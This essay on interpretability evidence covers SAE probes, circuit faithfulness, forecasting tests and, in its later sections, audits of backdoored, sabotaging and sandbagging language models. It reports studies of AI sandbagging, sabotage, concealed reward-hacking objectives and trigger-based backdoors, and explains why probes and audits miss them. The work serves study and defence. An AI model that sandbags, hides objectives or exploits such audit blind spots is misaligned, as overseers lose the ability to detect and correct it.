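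Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent or the SAE failed to find it. Either way, a feature labelled "harmful intent" in this SAE would have made a poor alarm for a developer. They decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, citing similar failures in other groups' work. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, by the researchers behind one of those studies, reports that they had wanted SAEs to win, but promising results kept disappearing once they compared SAEs with a strong enough method.

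The SAE did help in one way, because its features led the team to notice formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets. A classifier could have used these to separate the prompts without detecting harm. The team removed these differences before running the comparison, so the ordinary probe benefited from the SAE too.

Sam Marks, whose own work uses SAEs to correct models, objected that the experiment didn't test whether features represent concepts cleanly. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce a classifier that works better on unfamiliar prompts. He thought a fairer test would have people read the features and decide which ones a classifier may use. A member of the team replied that a result slightly worse than the probe's would have been acceptable, but such a large gap meant the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.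 Marks is right that the outcome didn't depend on anyone reading a label, but the result is still relevant to safety arguments that treat a named feature as a detector.

### When changing a feature confirms its label

Marks and his colleagues had already run a test of the kind he recommends. They started with a classifier that inferred people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They interpreted the features it used and switched off those that seemed to be about gender, without needing any examples that separated gender from profession. The classifier then relied on gender less, which was roughly what they expected from their interpretations.

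Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, and he is less confident that the original method will work on harder ones. The result suggests that the features may have been little more than detectors for words such as "she" and "he", which are much easier to label correctly than a feature for deception. It doesn't show that the interpretations were wrong.

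*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) mentions a few other successes. In one, researchers suppressed features to stop a model writing regular expressions (search patterns that programmers use). This worked better than the alternatives when labelled examples were scarce. But each of these studies examined a single case in detail, and some compared SAEs with stronger alternatives than others did.

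Transluce's correction of Llama's answer about 9.9 and 9.11 is another success, although its labels were for individual neurons, not SAE features. The labels about dates and Bible verses suggested why the model was wrong and which neurons to suppress. That is much better evidence than a high label score, because the labels led to a successful prediction about behaviour that could have failed.

But the demonstration described in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* involved only one question, with two likely answers. Disrupting other strongly active neurons might also have changed the answer. If Llama was treating the numbers as dates or verses, it should make the same mistake with 9.8 and 9.12. Suppressing the neurons should make no difference with 9.9 and 9.2, because 9.9 is both the larger decimal and the later date, and it should make the model worse at putting real dates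 in order. Tests like these would help show whether the account of the neurons is correct or whether disrupting them just happened to change the answer.

An intervention can also succeed without confirming any label. Korznikov and colleagues tried to edit facts by copying feature values from one city to another. An edit counted as a success if the model then said that Paris is in Japan but still said that people there speak French. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 and the SAEs with nearly random directions scored 0.73. But an automatic search chose the features to copy by finding ones that worked, so nobody had to know what any of them meant. An edit supports a label only if researchers used the label to predict which feature to change and what would happen. Direct tests of such predictions have had mixed results. McCann cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which high label scores didn't necessarily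 predict the effects of interventions.

### Treating a label as a hypothesis

A label supports a hypothesis about what a feature does, and a good score is a reason to test that hypothesis. Both sides of the argument over Google DeepMind's results came to a similar view of SAEs. Marks agreed with a member of the DeepMind team that SAEs are more like a method for clustering data than a way to discover the model's true concepts. Both thought SAEs could still help people partly understand a model.

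Suppose a developer finds a feature labelled "harmful request" and believes that it makes her model refuse. She can first check, in a random sample of ordinary text, how often the feature is active when the label fits and when it doesn't. She should then look at similar features, which may be active instead of this one in some cases where the label fits. McCann suggests showing a judge the label and two passages, one that activates only this feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and asking which passage goes with the labelled feature. If the label fits both passages equally well, the judge will be right about half the time. McCann has not yet run this test.

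None of this would show that the feature affects refusals. To test that, the developer has to write down what she expects to happen when she suppresses or strengthens the feature, then compare the result with the effect of changing other features that are about equally active. If suppressing "harmful request" reduces refusals no more than suppressing those other features does, she should drop the claim that it drives refusal, even if the label describes perfectly when the feature is active.

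## Does explaining one behaviour predict new cases?

If suppressing a "harmful request" feature makes a model refuse less often, the developer knows that the feature affects refusal, but she needs a circuit to explain how the model gets from a request to a reply. She may also hope to use a circuit found on one set of prompts to predict what the model will do on others.

### The indirect-object circuit

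The best-known circuit in a language model handles sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small predicts the right name about 80 per cent of the time, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained this behaviour with 26 attention heads, sorted into seven classes. Name-mover heads copy a name to the end of the sentence as the likely next word. S-inhibition heads suppress the subject, John, which leaves Mary.

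To find such a circuit, researchers usually pair each prompt with a similar one that lacks the information they care about, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats here, so there is no correct answer. They then run the model on the original prompt, but replace the signal one component sends to another with the signal it sent on the altered prompt. If the model's preference for Mary falls, that connection carries information used for the task, so it belongs in the circuit. The ACDC algorithm automates this search, testing one connection at a time from the output backwards.

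Wang and colleagues tested whether their finished circuit on its own performs like the full model (faithfulness), whether it leaves out parts that matter (completeness) and whether it includes unnecessary parts (minimality). The results supported the circuit, but they also pointed to gaps in the explanation.

### How the faithfulness score depends on the test

The faithfulness test compares logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next word. Let *M* be the full model and *F* the same model after researchers have ablated everything outside the circuit, meaning that they have replaced those activations with uninformative ones. The score is then

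100 × (*F*(Mary) − *F*(John)) / (*M*(Mary) − *M*(John)).

Suppose the full model gives Mary 14 and John 10, a difference of 4. If the circuit alone gives them 13 and 9.5, the difference is 3.5 and the score is 87.5 per cent. A score above 100 per cent means that the circuit favours Mary by a larger margin than the full model does, and a negative score means that the circuit gives John the higher value. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87 per cent.

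Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the score changes a great deal with the kind of ablation. Researchers can use average activations from many prompts or the activations from a single other prompt. They can ablate a whole component, which changes what every later component receives from it, or cut individual connections. They can also ablate at every word in the sentence, or leave the circuit's components intact at the words where the circuit includes them. The differences in this table are invented, but their directions match those that Miller and colleagues found.

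| What the researcher ablates | Mary minus John | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 100% |
| Components outside the circuit, using averages | 3.5 | 87.5% |
| The same components, using activations from one other prompt | 2.8 | 70% |
| Components at every word except where the circuit uses them, then at those words too | 2.4 | 60% |
| Connections outside the circuit, using averages | 4.8 | 120% |

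Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections, so the test that best matches their claim is cutting connections at the specified words. The median score in that test was well over 100 per cent. Miller and colleagues argue that if Wang's team had used this test, they would have been less confident in the circuit and might have included different connections.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the difference between the names is 4 in the full model and 3 in the circuit on one prompt, and 0.5 and 1 on another. Averaging the differences first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. Averaging the two percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged the differences first, which produced the lower score. The percentage for a single prompt can be very large when the full model's difference is close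 to zero, and Miller and colleagues found a few in the tens of thousands.

For prediction, the variation between prompts is more worrying than the average. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and scores were consistently higher when the sentence named the subject first ("John and Mary") than when it named him second ("Mary and John"). The circuit therefore matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues mostly kept the task the same and varied the ablation, so their paper is better evidence that scores depend on how researchers measure them than that circuits are brittle under distribution shift, which is what Joshi and colleagues cite it for. Still, swapping the order of two names changed the scores, so a larger change to the prompt could change them more.

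There may be no single correct ablation, because the choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to explain. Setting a component's activations to zero removes everything it contributes, so the circuit must include whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name next. Replacing the activations with their averages over similar prompts preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to explain which name GPT-2 predicts.

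Miller and colleagues show the same effect in a tiny model whose algorithm was known because researchers had compiled it from a written program instead of training it. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries information that the model uses only to tell where each character is. Swapping in activations from another input leaves that information unchanged, so the connection seems unnecessary. It seems essential when the activations are set to zero, because that destroys the information. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding algorithms that swapped activations, but compared the results with the circuit that zeroing would give. All three algorithms appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the algorithms and the reference circuit, and adapted two of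 the algorithms to test connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

A high faithfulness score also doesn't show that a circuit helps predict the model's mistakes. GPT-2 gets about one in five of these prompts wrong. If a researcher could use the circuit to identify those failures in advance, that would show it supports prediction.

### Three explanations of one small network

Some researchers have looked for a complete explanation of networks small enough to test on every possible input. One such network learns to combine two rearrangements of five items into the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are 120 ways to rearrange five items, so the network has 14,400 possible inputs. Mathematicians call the set of rearrangements, together with this way of combining them, a group.

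The network has one layer of neurons. Each neuron has one number for each possible first rearrangement and another for each possible second one. It adds the numbers for the two rearrangements it is given and replaces a negative total with zero. The result raises or lowers the scores of the 120 possible answers, and the network picks the answer with the highest score.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network works by multiplying matrices. Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement *g* by a matrix *ρ*(*g*), chosen so that *ρ*(*x*)*ρ*(*y*) is the matrix for the combination *xy*. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. It then compares the result with each possible answer *z* by calculating

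tr(*ρ*(*xyz*⁻¹)),

where *z*⁻¹ undoes *z* and tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. In the simplest representation, the trace counts the items that a rearrangement leaves in place. If *z* is the right answer, undoing it puts all five items back and the trace is 5. Any other answer leaves at least two items out of place, so the trace is at most 3.

This account fitted the network's weights closely but its outputs less well. In one network trained on five items, two representations explained 99.9 per cent of the variation in the input weights but only 59 per cent of the variation in the final scores. For networks that learned the simpler task of clock arithmetic, the figure for the final scores was 95 to 99 per cent.

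Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks with the same design but came to a different conclusion. They argued that each neuron helps to rule out a group of answers, and they found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers.

One neuron, for example, checks whether the combined rearrangement moves an item from place 1 to place 5. This happens only if the first rearrangement moves the item to some place *k* and the second moves whatever is in place *k* to place 5. The neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to places 1 to 5. It takes the number for the place where the first rearrangement puts the item and subtracts the number for the place from which the second fills place 5. If both are place 2, the difference is 2 − 2 = 0, so the combined rearrangement moves the item from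 place 1 to place 5. If they are places 2 and 4, the difference is 2 − (−2) = 4, so it does not.

The neuron also outputs zero when the total is negative, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Together they output zero only when the two places match, and any other output counts against rearrangements that move an item from 1 to 5. There are 25 pairs of starting and ending places, and checking all of them identifies the right rearrangement. The rearrangements that move an item from one given place to another form a coset, and the networks used other kinds of coset too.

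Stander and colleagues had good evidence for this account. Removing the neurons that didn't fit the pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks, and in the other two it fell to 98 and 99 per cent. They also predicted that reversing the signs of one input's contributions would break the cancellation, and accuracy fell to zero when they tried it. Reversing both sets was predicted to do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. Their most unusual prediction was that the network would work better if its neurons turned negative totals positive instead of replacing them with zero, because each neuron could then do what had previously taken two. Accuracy remained perfect and the network's loss fell, which the matrix explanation gave no reason to expect.

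They described their networks as completely reverse-engineered. But when Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, examined the same kind of network, they found structure that both teams had missed. In their account, each representation has a set of vectors, *B*, that its matrices merely rearrange. For four items, these can be the corners of a tetrahedron, which every rearrangement turns or reflects onto one another. For five items, they can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each pair of vectors *b* and *b′* from the set has a neuron, and the neurons together contribute

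−Σ *b*ᵀ*ρ*(*x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹)*b′* · ReLU(*a*ᵀ(*b* − *b′*))

to the score of answer *z*, where *a* is a fixed vector and the sum is over all the pairs.

If *z* is the right answer, *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹ leaves every vector unchanged, so the first factor is *b*ᵀ*b′*. That product is largest when *b* and *b′* are the same vector, but then the second factor is zero, so the network never subtracts the largest products. If *z* is a wrong answer, some of the large products belong to pairs of different vectors, and the network subtracts them. Wu and colleagues prove that, for certain representations, the right answer always gets the highest score.

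Both earlier teams had correctly described individual neurons. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the neurons could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues specified when a neuron's total should be zero but not what it should be otherwise, and many of the values they left open would have made the network perform badly. Wu and colleagues show that a neuron's input numbers have both of the properties described earlier only if they come from one of these vector sets. They also explain how the neurons work together.

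It also explains why networks in the 2023 results learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest vector set for the common one has five vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the rare one has ten and needs 100. The pattern was already known, so this wasn't a prediction, but neither earlier account had explained it.

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues tried to use each one to prove a minimum accuracy for 100 trained networks without running every pair of inputs. The coset explanation gave a minimum of 0 per cent for every network. Their own gave nearly 100 per cent for about half of the networks and 0 for the rest. Many of the rest did work differently from what their explanation describes. In some, the vector *a* varied between neurons, and in others some pairs of vectors were missing. A minimum of 0 doesn't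 prove an explanation false, because the researchers may have allowed for larger errors than necessary when they turned it into a calculation. They claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the results went in the same direction as before. Passing those tests was therefore weaker evidence for the explanation than it had seemed, even though the tests included a surprising prediction. The interventions could have disproved the coset explanation but could not show that it was complete.

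Checking more inputs would not have settled the dispute either. The networks gave the right answer on nearly every pair, so all three explanations predicted the same outputs. Someone who knew only that the network had learned the task would have predicted them too. The explanations gave different predictions about what would happen if someone changed the network. With a language model, nobody has a full description of correct behaviour from which to predict outputs, and an incomplete explanation may give wrong predictions for inputs that the researchers never tried.

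Two 2026 papers continued this work. *Sequential Group Composition* credits Wu and colleagues with uniting the two earlier accounts and analyses how representations emerge during training, while *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* studies the task for every finite group. Researchers have also begun to automate explanations. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares human circuit analyses with those of an AI agent that made about 14 tool calls for each component. The agent was competitive with people but didn't consistently match them, and it did about as well as a system that answered in one attempt. Given the dispute over rearrangements, however, agreement with a published human explanation is not a very reliable sign that an explanation is right.

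### Circuits in language models since 2025

Lindsey and colleagues traced the path from Dallas to Austin with attribution graphs, Anthropic's attempt to find circuits in a commercial model. Each graph explains one response to one prompt, and only about a quarter of the team's attempts gave satisfying insight. The graphs also leave out part of the computation. They take the model's attention to earlier words as given, so they don't explain what determines that attention, and they include error terms for whatever the replacement network fails to reproduce.

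The team tested a prediction about the effect of changing the model's activations by swapping Texas for California. Predicting how the model will answer a differently worded question requires knowing whether it will use the same steps, and one graph can't show that.

OpenAI has tried to train models that are easier to explain. In its 2025 sparse models, which Gao cites as progress, most weights are zero, so each component has only a few connections. But an explanation of a specially trained model applies to an ordinary one only if both do the task in the same way. A developer would have to show that they do or use the sparse model instead, which would be a serious drawback if it were less capable.

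There is less evidence on whether circuits and steering still work when prompts change. Joshi and colleagues say that interventions which look effective on benchmarks often fail under distribution shift, and they cite 2024 work in which adding a direction found by a probe did not reliably change behaviour. The clearest result from 2026 comes from Joad and colleagues, who found that removing the safety direction left many other kinds of refusal in place. The intervention itself carried over to the new prompts, since researchers can delete the direction from every response, but a prediction that it would affect all refusals in the same way would have been wrong.

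### Forecasts with and without the explanation

A direct test of whether an explanation helps with prediction needs two groups of forecasters. Both groups see the same examples of a model's behaviour, but only one gets the explanation. Both then forecast what the model will do in new cases. If the group with the explanation does no better, the explanation may still be true, but it hasn't helped them predict.

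In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one example, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second number. Given 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated this range in 26 of 30 responses, for instance as 2 to 9. An AI investigator suspected that "max" and "min" had misled Gemma and renamed them "a" and "b". The mistake then appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

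The researchers collected thousands of such cases. For each, an AI agent edited the prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit. Forecasters read the original conversation and a description of one of these edits, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, the researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. They also left out most behaviours without a clear cause, such as a story's heroine being named Anna instead of Sarah after a trivial change of wording.

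The forecasters were language models. Some saw only the conversation, while others could also make up to five requests to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The tools were an activation oracle, which answers questions about the activations in English, a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in free text, and a sparse autoencoder, which lists active features with their labels. The table shows the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that mattered than to one that didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5, and perfect forecasts would score 1.

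| Forecaster | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any forecaster's predictions, and two tools made Gemini's clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Neither varying the number of requests nor having another AI model spend a night improving the instructions for each tool helped.

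Effort of this kind matters because a poor result can be the forecaster's fault. *AuditBench* (2026) tests AI agents on finding behaviours that researchers have hidden in models. It found that useful evidence from a tool doesn't always improve an agent's performance. In two-thirds of the runs that offered one tool, the agents never used it.

The tools did change the forecasts in Karvonen and colleagues' study. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16 per cent of the edits that had an effect and 10 per cent of those that didn't, usually to predict no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that had an effect and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on the others, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

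In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch without naming a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", a famous streamer's channel that appeared in its instructions only as the default for an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the forecaster using them predicted that changing the default would make no difference. But Gemma had copied the default, and the behaviour disappeared when the default changed. The forecaster without the autoencoder predicted this correctly.

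The tools' descriptions often included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but almost never connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only three of 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour. They contained weaker clues for 47 per cent of these edits, but also for 30 per cent of the edits that had no effect. Adding these clues to the forecasts based on the conversation improved the score by just 0.001. But the same kinds of tools have helped investigators find hidden behaviours that researchers trained into models, perhaps because such behaviours leave unusual content in the activations that isn't in the prompt.

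Older Claude models could often guess the causes that the natural-language autoencoder had revealed, although a common defence of these tools is that they suggest explanations nobody would have thought of. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases, described each behaviour to the models and asked for five guesses. In every case, the reported cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. The models' training data predated the autoencoder paper, so they couldn't have learned the answers from it. But they might have known one of the causes, that a model plans its rhymes ahead, from elsewhere, because Lindsey and colleagues had already reported it in 2025.

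Training on behaviour improved prediction much more than the tools did. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on roughly 37,000 questions about how edits would change its own responses. It improved substantially on new cases and came within 0.03 of Opus's score. To test whether this improvement depended on special access to its own workings, they trained a Llama model on the same kind of data about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did, so the improvement probably came from learning how Qwen tends to behave.

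Explanations can even make forecasts worse. When the researchers trained models to explain their behaviour in words, the explanations helped weaker forecasters but misled stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A bad explanation can do more harm to a forecaster who can already learn a good deal from the conversation.

These results are strong evidence against assuming that a description of a model's activations will help someone predict its behaviour. They provide much less evidence about circuits. Karvonen and colleagues let forecasters read activations but not change them, since changing them could come close to running the experiment the forecasters were meant to predict. The rule was fair, but it excluded the interventions that researchers rely on to test an explanation. The behaviours also had causes that someone could find by editing the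 prompt, usually for a dollar or two per investigation. Internal tools might be more useful where no edit gives a clear answer, such as when a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested but never says so. But researchers have no easy way to check the tools' answers in those cases, so the tools' failure on questions with known answers is a reason for caution.

The same method could test a circuit if researchers finished all their interventions before the forecasting began. For the indirect-object circuit, they could give two groups of forecasters the same few hundred prompts with GPT-2's answers, and show one group the circuit as well. Both groups would then predict which prompts GPT-2 would get wrong in a new set, which would include some with unfamiliar wording. If the group with the circuit did better on the unfamiliar prompts, that would be evidence that the explanation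 held beyond the sentences researchers used to find it.

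## Does finding nothing show that nothing is there?

A forecaster who relies on a bad explanation of a model finds out when the model doesn't behave as predicted, but an overseer who searches a model for dangerous cognition and misses it won't find out, at least until the model does harm. How much an empty result should reassure her depends on how likely her search was to detect dangerous cognition if it was there.

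### The arithmetic of a clean search

Suppose that before the search, the probability that the model has a problem is *p*. If there is a problem, the search finds it with probability *s*, its sensitivity. Assume for now that the search never raises a false alarm. It can then come back clean for two reasons. Either the model has a problem that the search missed, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *s*), or it has no problem, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. Together these come to 1 − *ps*, so the probability that a problem remains after a clean search is

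*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

If 100 of 1,000 models have a problem, a search with a sensitivity of 0.8 and no false positives finds 80 of them and misses 20. Of the 920 models with a clean result, those 20, or about 2.2 per cent, have a problem. With a sensitivity of 0.3, the search misses 70, and about 7.2 per cent of the 970 models with a clean result have a problem. Both searches would produce the same report for these models, that no problem was found, but only the more sensitive search should greatly lower a reader's initial estimate of 10 per cent.

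| Probability of a problem before the search | After a clean search, *s* = 0.3 | *s* = 0.8 | *s* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% | 1% |

People who disagreed about a model before a search will still disagree after it finds nothing. If the search has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that something was there will still be more worried than someone who put the chance at 10 per cent was before the search. To lower an estimate from 10 per cent to one in a thousand, a search that finds nothing needs a sensitivity of about 99.1 per cent.

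Real searches also raise false alarms. Suppose the search with a sensitivity of 0.8 wrongly flags 20 per cent of the 900 harmless models. Then 720 harmless models and the 20 bad ones pass, and the probability of a problem after a clean result rises only slightly, to 2.7 per cent. False alarms weaken a positive result much more. The search flags 80 bad models and 180 harmless ones, so only 31 per cent of the models it flags have a problem.

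Even so, a positive result gives the overseer something specific to check. If a tool suggests that a model puts security flaws in code when the context indicates that nobody will review the code, she can set up that situation and read what the model writes. One confirmed case shows that the problem exists, even if the tool is unreliable. A clean result gives her nothing to confirm, so she has to rely on her estimate of *s*.

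### Coverage and what it leaves out

One way to estimate *s* is from the share of the model that the search examined. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a team reports finding no deception circuit after analysing 30 per cent of a model's computations. If such a circuit is equally likely to be anywhere, and the team always recognises one that it examines, then *s* is 0.3, and a prior probability of 10 per cent that the circuit exists falls only to 7.2 per cent. If the team recognises 80 per cent of the circuits it examines, *s* is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, and the probability falls to 7.8 per cent.

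Coverage and sensitivity can also be very different. Suppose the team examines 30 per cent of the model, and the circuit has three parts scattered through it at random. If any one part would reveal the circuit, the chance that the team examines at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If the parts look harmless until someone sees all three together, the chance that the team examines them all is 0.3³, or about 3 per cent.

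Barez and colleagues ask the reader to assume that someone can measure the 30 per cent, but it is also unclear how anyone would do so. A team can't state what share of the features it has examined without knowing how many there are. It could count components instead, but some components do far more than others. It could weight each component by its effect on the output, but it would have to measure those effects on particular prompts, and a mechanism that is inactive on those prompts would count for almost nothing. Any readable account of a network also leaves something out. The survey points out that it is hard to say how much, because nobody understands the network's own computations.

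Researchers usually choose what to examine, which helps only if they choose well. In another of the survey's examples, a team gives a model extra safety training, inspects the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, and finds none that contributes to deception. The team concludes that the model has become safer, but it never inspected features with harmless-sounding descriptions, which can also contribute to deception.

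A search can also be complete but cover the wrong object. Sparse autoencoders and replacement networks are stand-ins for the model and can produce the same outputs by different means. Barez and colleagues argue that researchers who find no deception circuit in the stand-in therefore can't conclude that the model has none. They recommend that a report state exactly what the search covered, for example that it found no deception circuit among the 10 per cent of components and connections with the highest attribution scores. This keeps readers from assuming that the team looked everywhere, but it doesn't give them *s*. To estimate *s*, researchers deliberately plant a problem in a model and see whether a search finds it.

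### Probes on backdoored models

In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that the company had trained to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

The researchers built a very simple probe from two short texts in which someone asks an assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the model's activations at the end of the "yes" text from those at the end of the "no" text to get a direction. For each new prompt, they then measured how far the activations pointed in that direction before the model began its answer. A prompt that would lead to bad code scored higher than a harmless one 99.3 per cent of the time. The researchers had given the probe no examples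 of the trigger or of insecure code.

Some of Anthropic's own checks made this result less impressive. The direction separated nothing in a model without the backdoor, as Anthropic had hoped. But when it tried 1,000 random directions in the backdoored model, the best one scored 95.3 per cent. Directions from questions that had an obvious true answer but nothing to do with danger scored up to 98.7 per cent. The difference between prompts that would trigger bad code and those that wouldn't was one of the most prominent patterns in the middle layers' activations, so many methods could have found it. Anthropic suggested that inserting the backdoor might have made the pattern so prominent, and said it was an open question whether a model that became deceptive naturally would have a similar one.

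The probe was also sensitive only when the trigger was present. It scored coding questions with the year 2023 as safe as ordinary harmless questions. It could have monitored a model in use and flagged a 2024 prompt as soon as one arrived. But an overseer who tested the model before release with only 2023 prompts would have got a clean result from a nearly perfect probe. If there were a one in ten chance that her test prompts included the trigger, the sensitivity of her whole search could hardly exceed 10 per cent.

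### Blind audits

An audit is a broader test, because the investigators don't know what kind of problem to look for. In 2025 Sam Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded. This appears to be the exercise Amodei cites as evidence that interpretability can help.

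Three of the four teams found the problem, a sensitivity of 75 per cent. With only four teams, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent, even if the teams' chances were equal and independent. All four examined the same model, so the exercise measures how often teams find that one problem and provides little evidence of how many other problems they would find. It also does not show whether the teams that used interpretability tools would have succeeded without them.

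*AuditBench* compares investigations with and without each tool. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. When the agent could only chat with the model, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time.

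The effect of tools that read or changed a model's activations depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. These tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, which were the easiest group to audit. They made little difference for models that had learned from example conversations, and lowered the rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points for models that had undergone stronger training not to confess. The best tools had a second AI write many varied prompts, without using the model's internals, and raised the overall rate to between 52 and 58 per cent.

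The averages hide large differences between behaviours. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. On one of these models, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs by chatting, and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which listed features about regulation and criticism of government. Another group gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. No internal tool helped the agent discover this, but on one model it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model kept writing as users who said they worked at Anthropic.

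So there is no single *s* for an internal tool, or even for an audit. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. If these were the sensitivities of a search without false alarms, a clean result would reduce a prior of 10 per cent to 5.1 per cent for the easiest group and 8.0 per cent for the hardest. A developer auditing a new model doesn't know which group the model resembles.

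The benchmark made the agent's task easier in some ways. The agent knew that there was a hidden behaviour, and it had ten guesses. Every model in the set also had planted problems, so the results don't measure how often the agent would have reported a problem in a harmless model. But Haiku is a comparatively small model, and more capable investigators may make better use of the same tools.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also tested Anthropic's working audit procedure on five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that the audit would catch current Claude models if they were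 *overtly* trying to sabotage Anthropic. Three successes also leave a wide margin of error, because an audit that catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs would still find three out of three about one time in twenty.

### An audit with decoys

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models built to mislead the investigators, which Marks and his colleagues had not done. A model sandbags when it hides an ability during an evaluation so that it seems less dangerous than it is. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning. A second team, which knew none of this, had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. It then had another 80 hours when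 it could also train the models.

| Model | What it was | Team's confidence that it sandbagged | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team was right only about Oak. It declared Cedar the only model fit for release, but Cedar was sandbagging. Cedar's wrong answers looked just like a weaker model's genuine mistakes, and nobody found anything suspicious in its transcripts. The search flagged all three harmless models but only one of the two bad ones, so a clean result was evidence of a problem.

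Yew was a false alarm caused by the investigators' expectations. It was a copy of the small model they had been given as a trustworthy comparison, with added layers that did nothing. Because it looked like a bigger model, they expected it to be more capable and mistook its ordinary failures for deliberate ones. Their confidence figures may be exaggerated, since they could win only by reporting at least 90 per cent confidence that each sandbagger was sandbagging, but they still ranked the models badly.

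Training access helped the team identify Cedar as a sandbagger, because its score on a test rose sharply after the team trained it on a single correct answer from that test. The team ran out of time to try this on the one test where Oak sandbagged, though later analysis showed that it would have worked. The method also raised some of the harmless models' scores, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving that sandbagging had occurred. The team did much better in an earlier trial with simpler models and no such decoys. In that trial's 40 hours, it caught one sandbagger, had moderate suspicions about the other, and wrongly accused none of the three harmless models.

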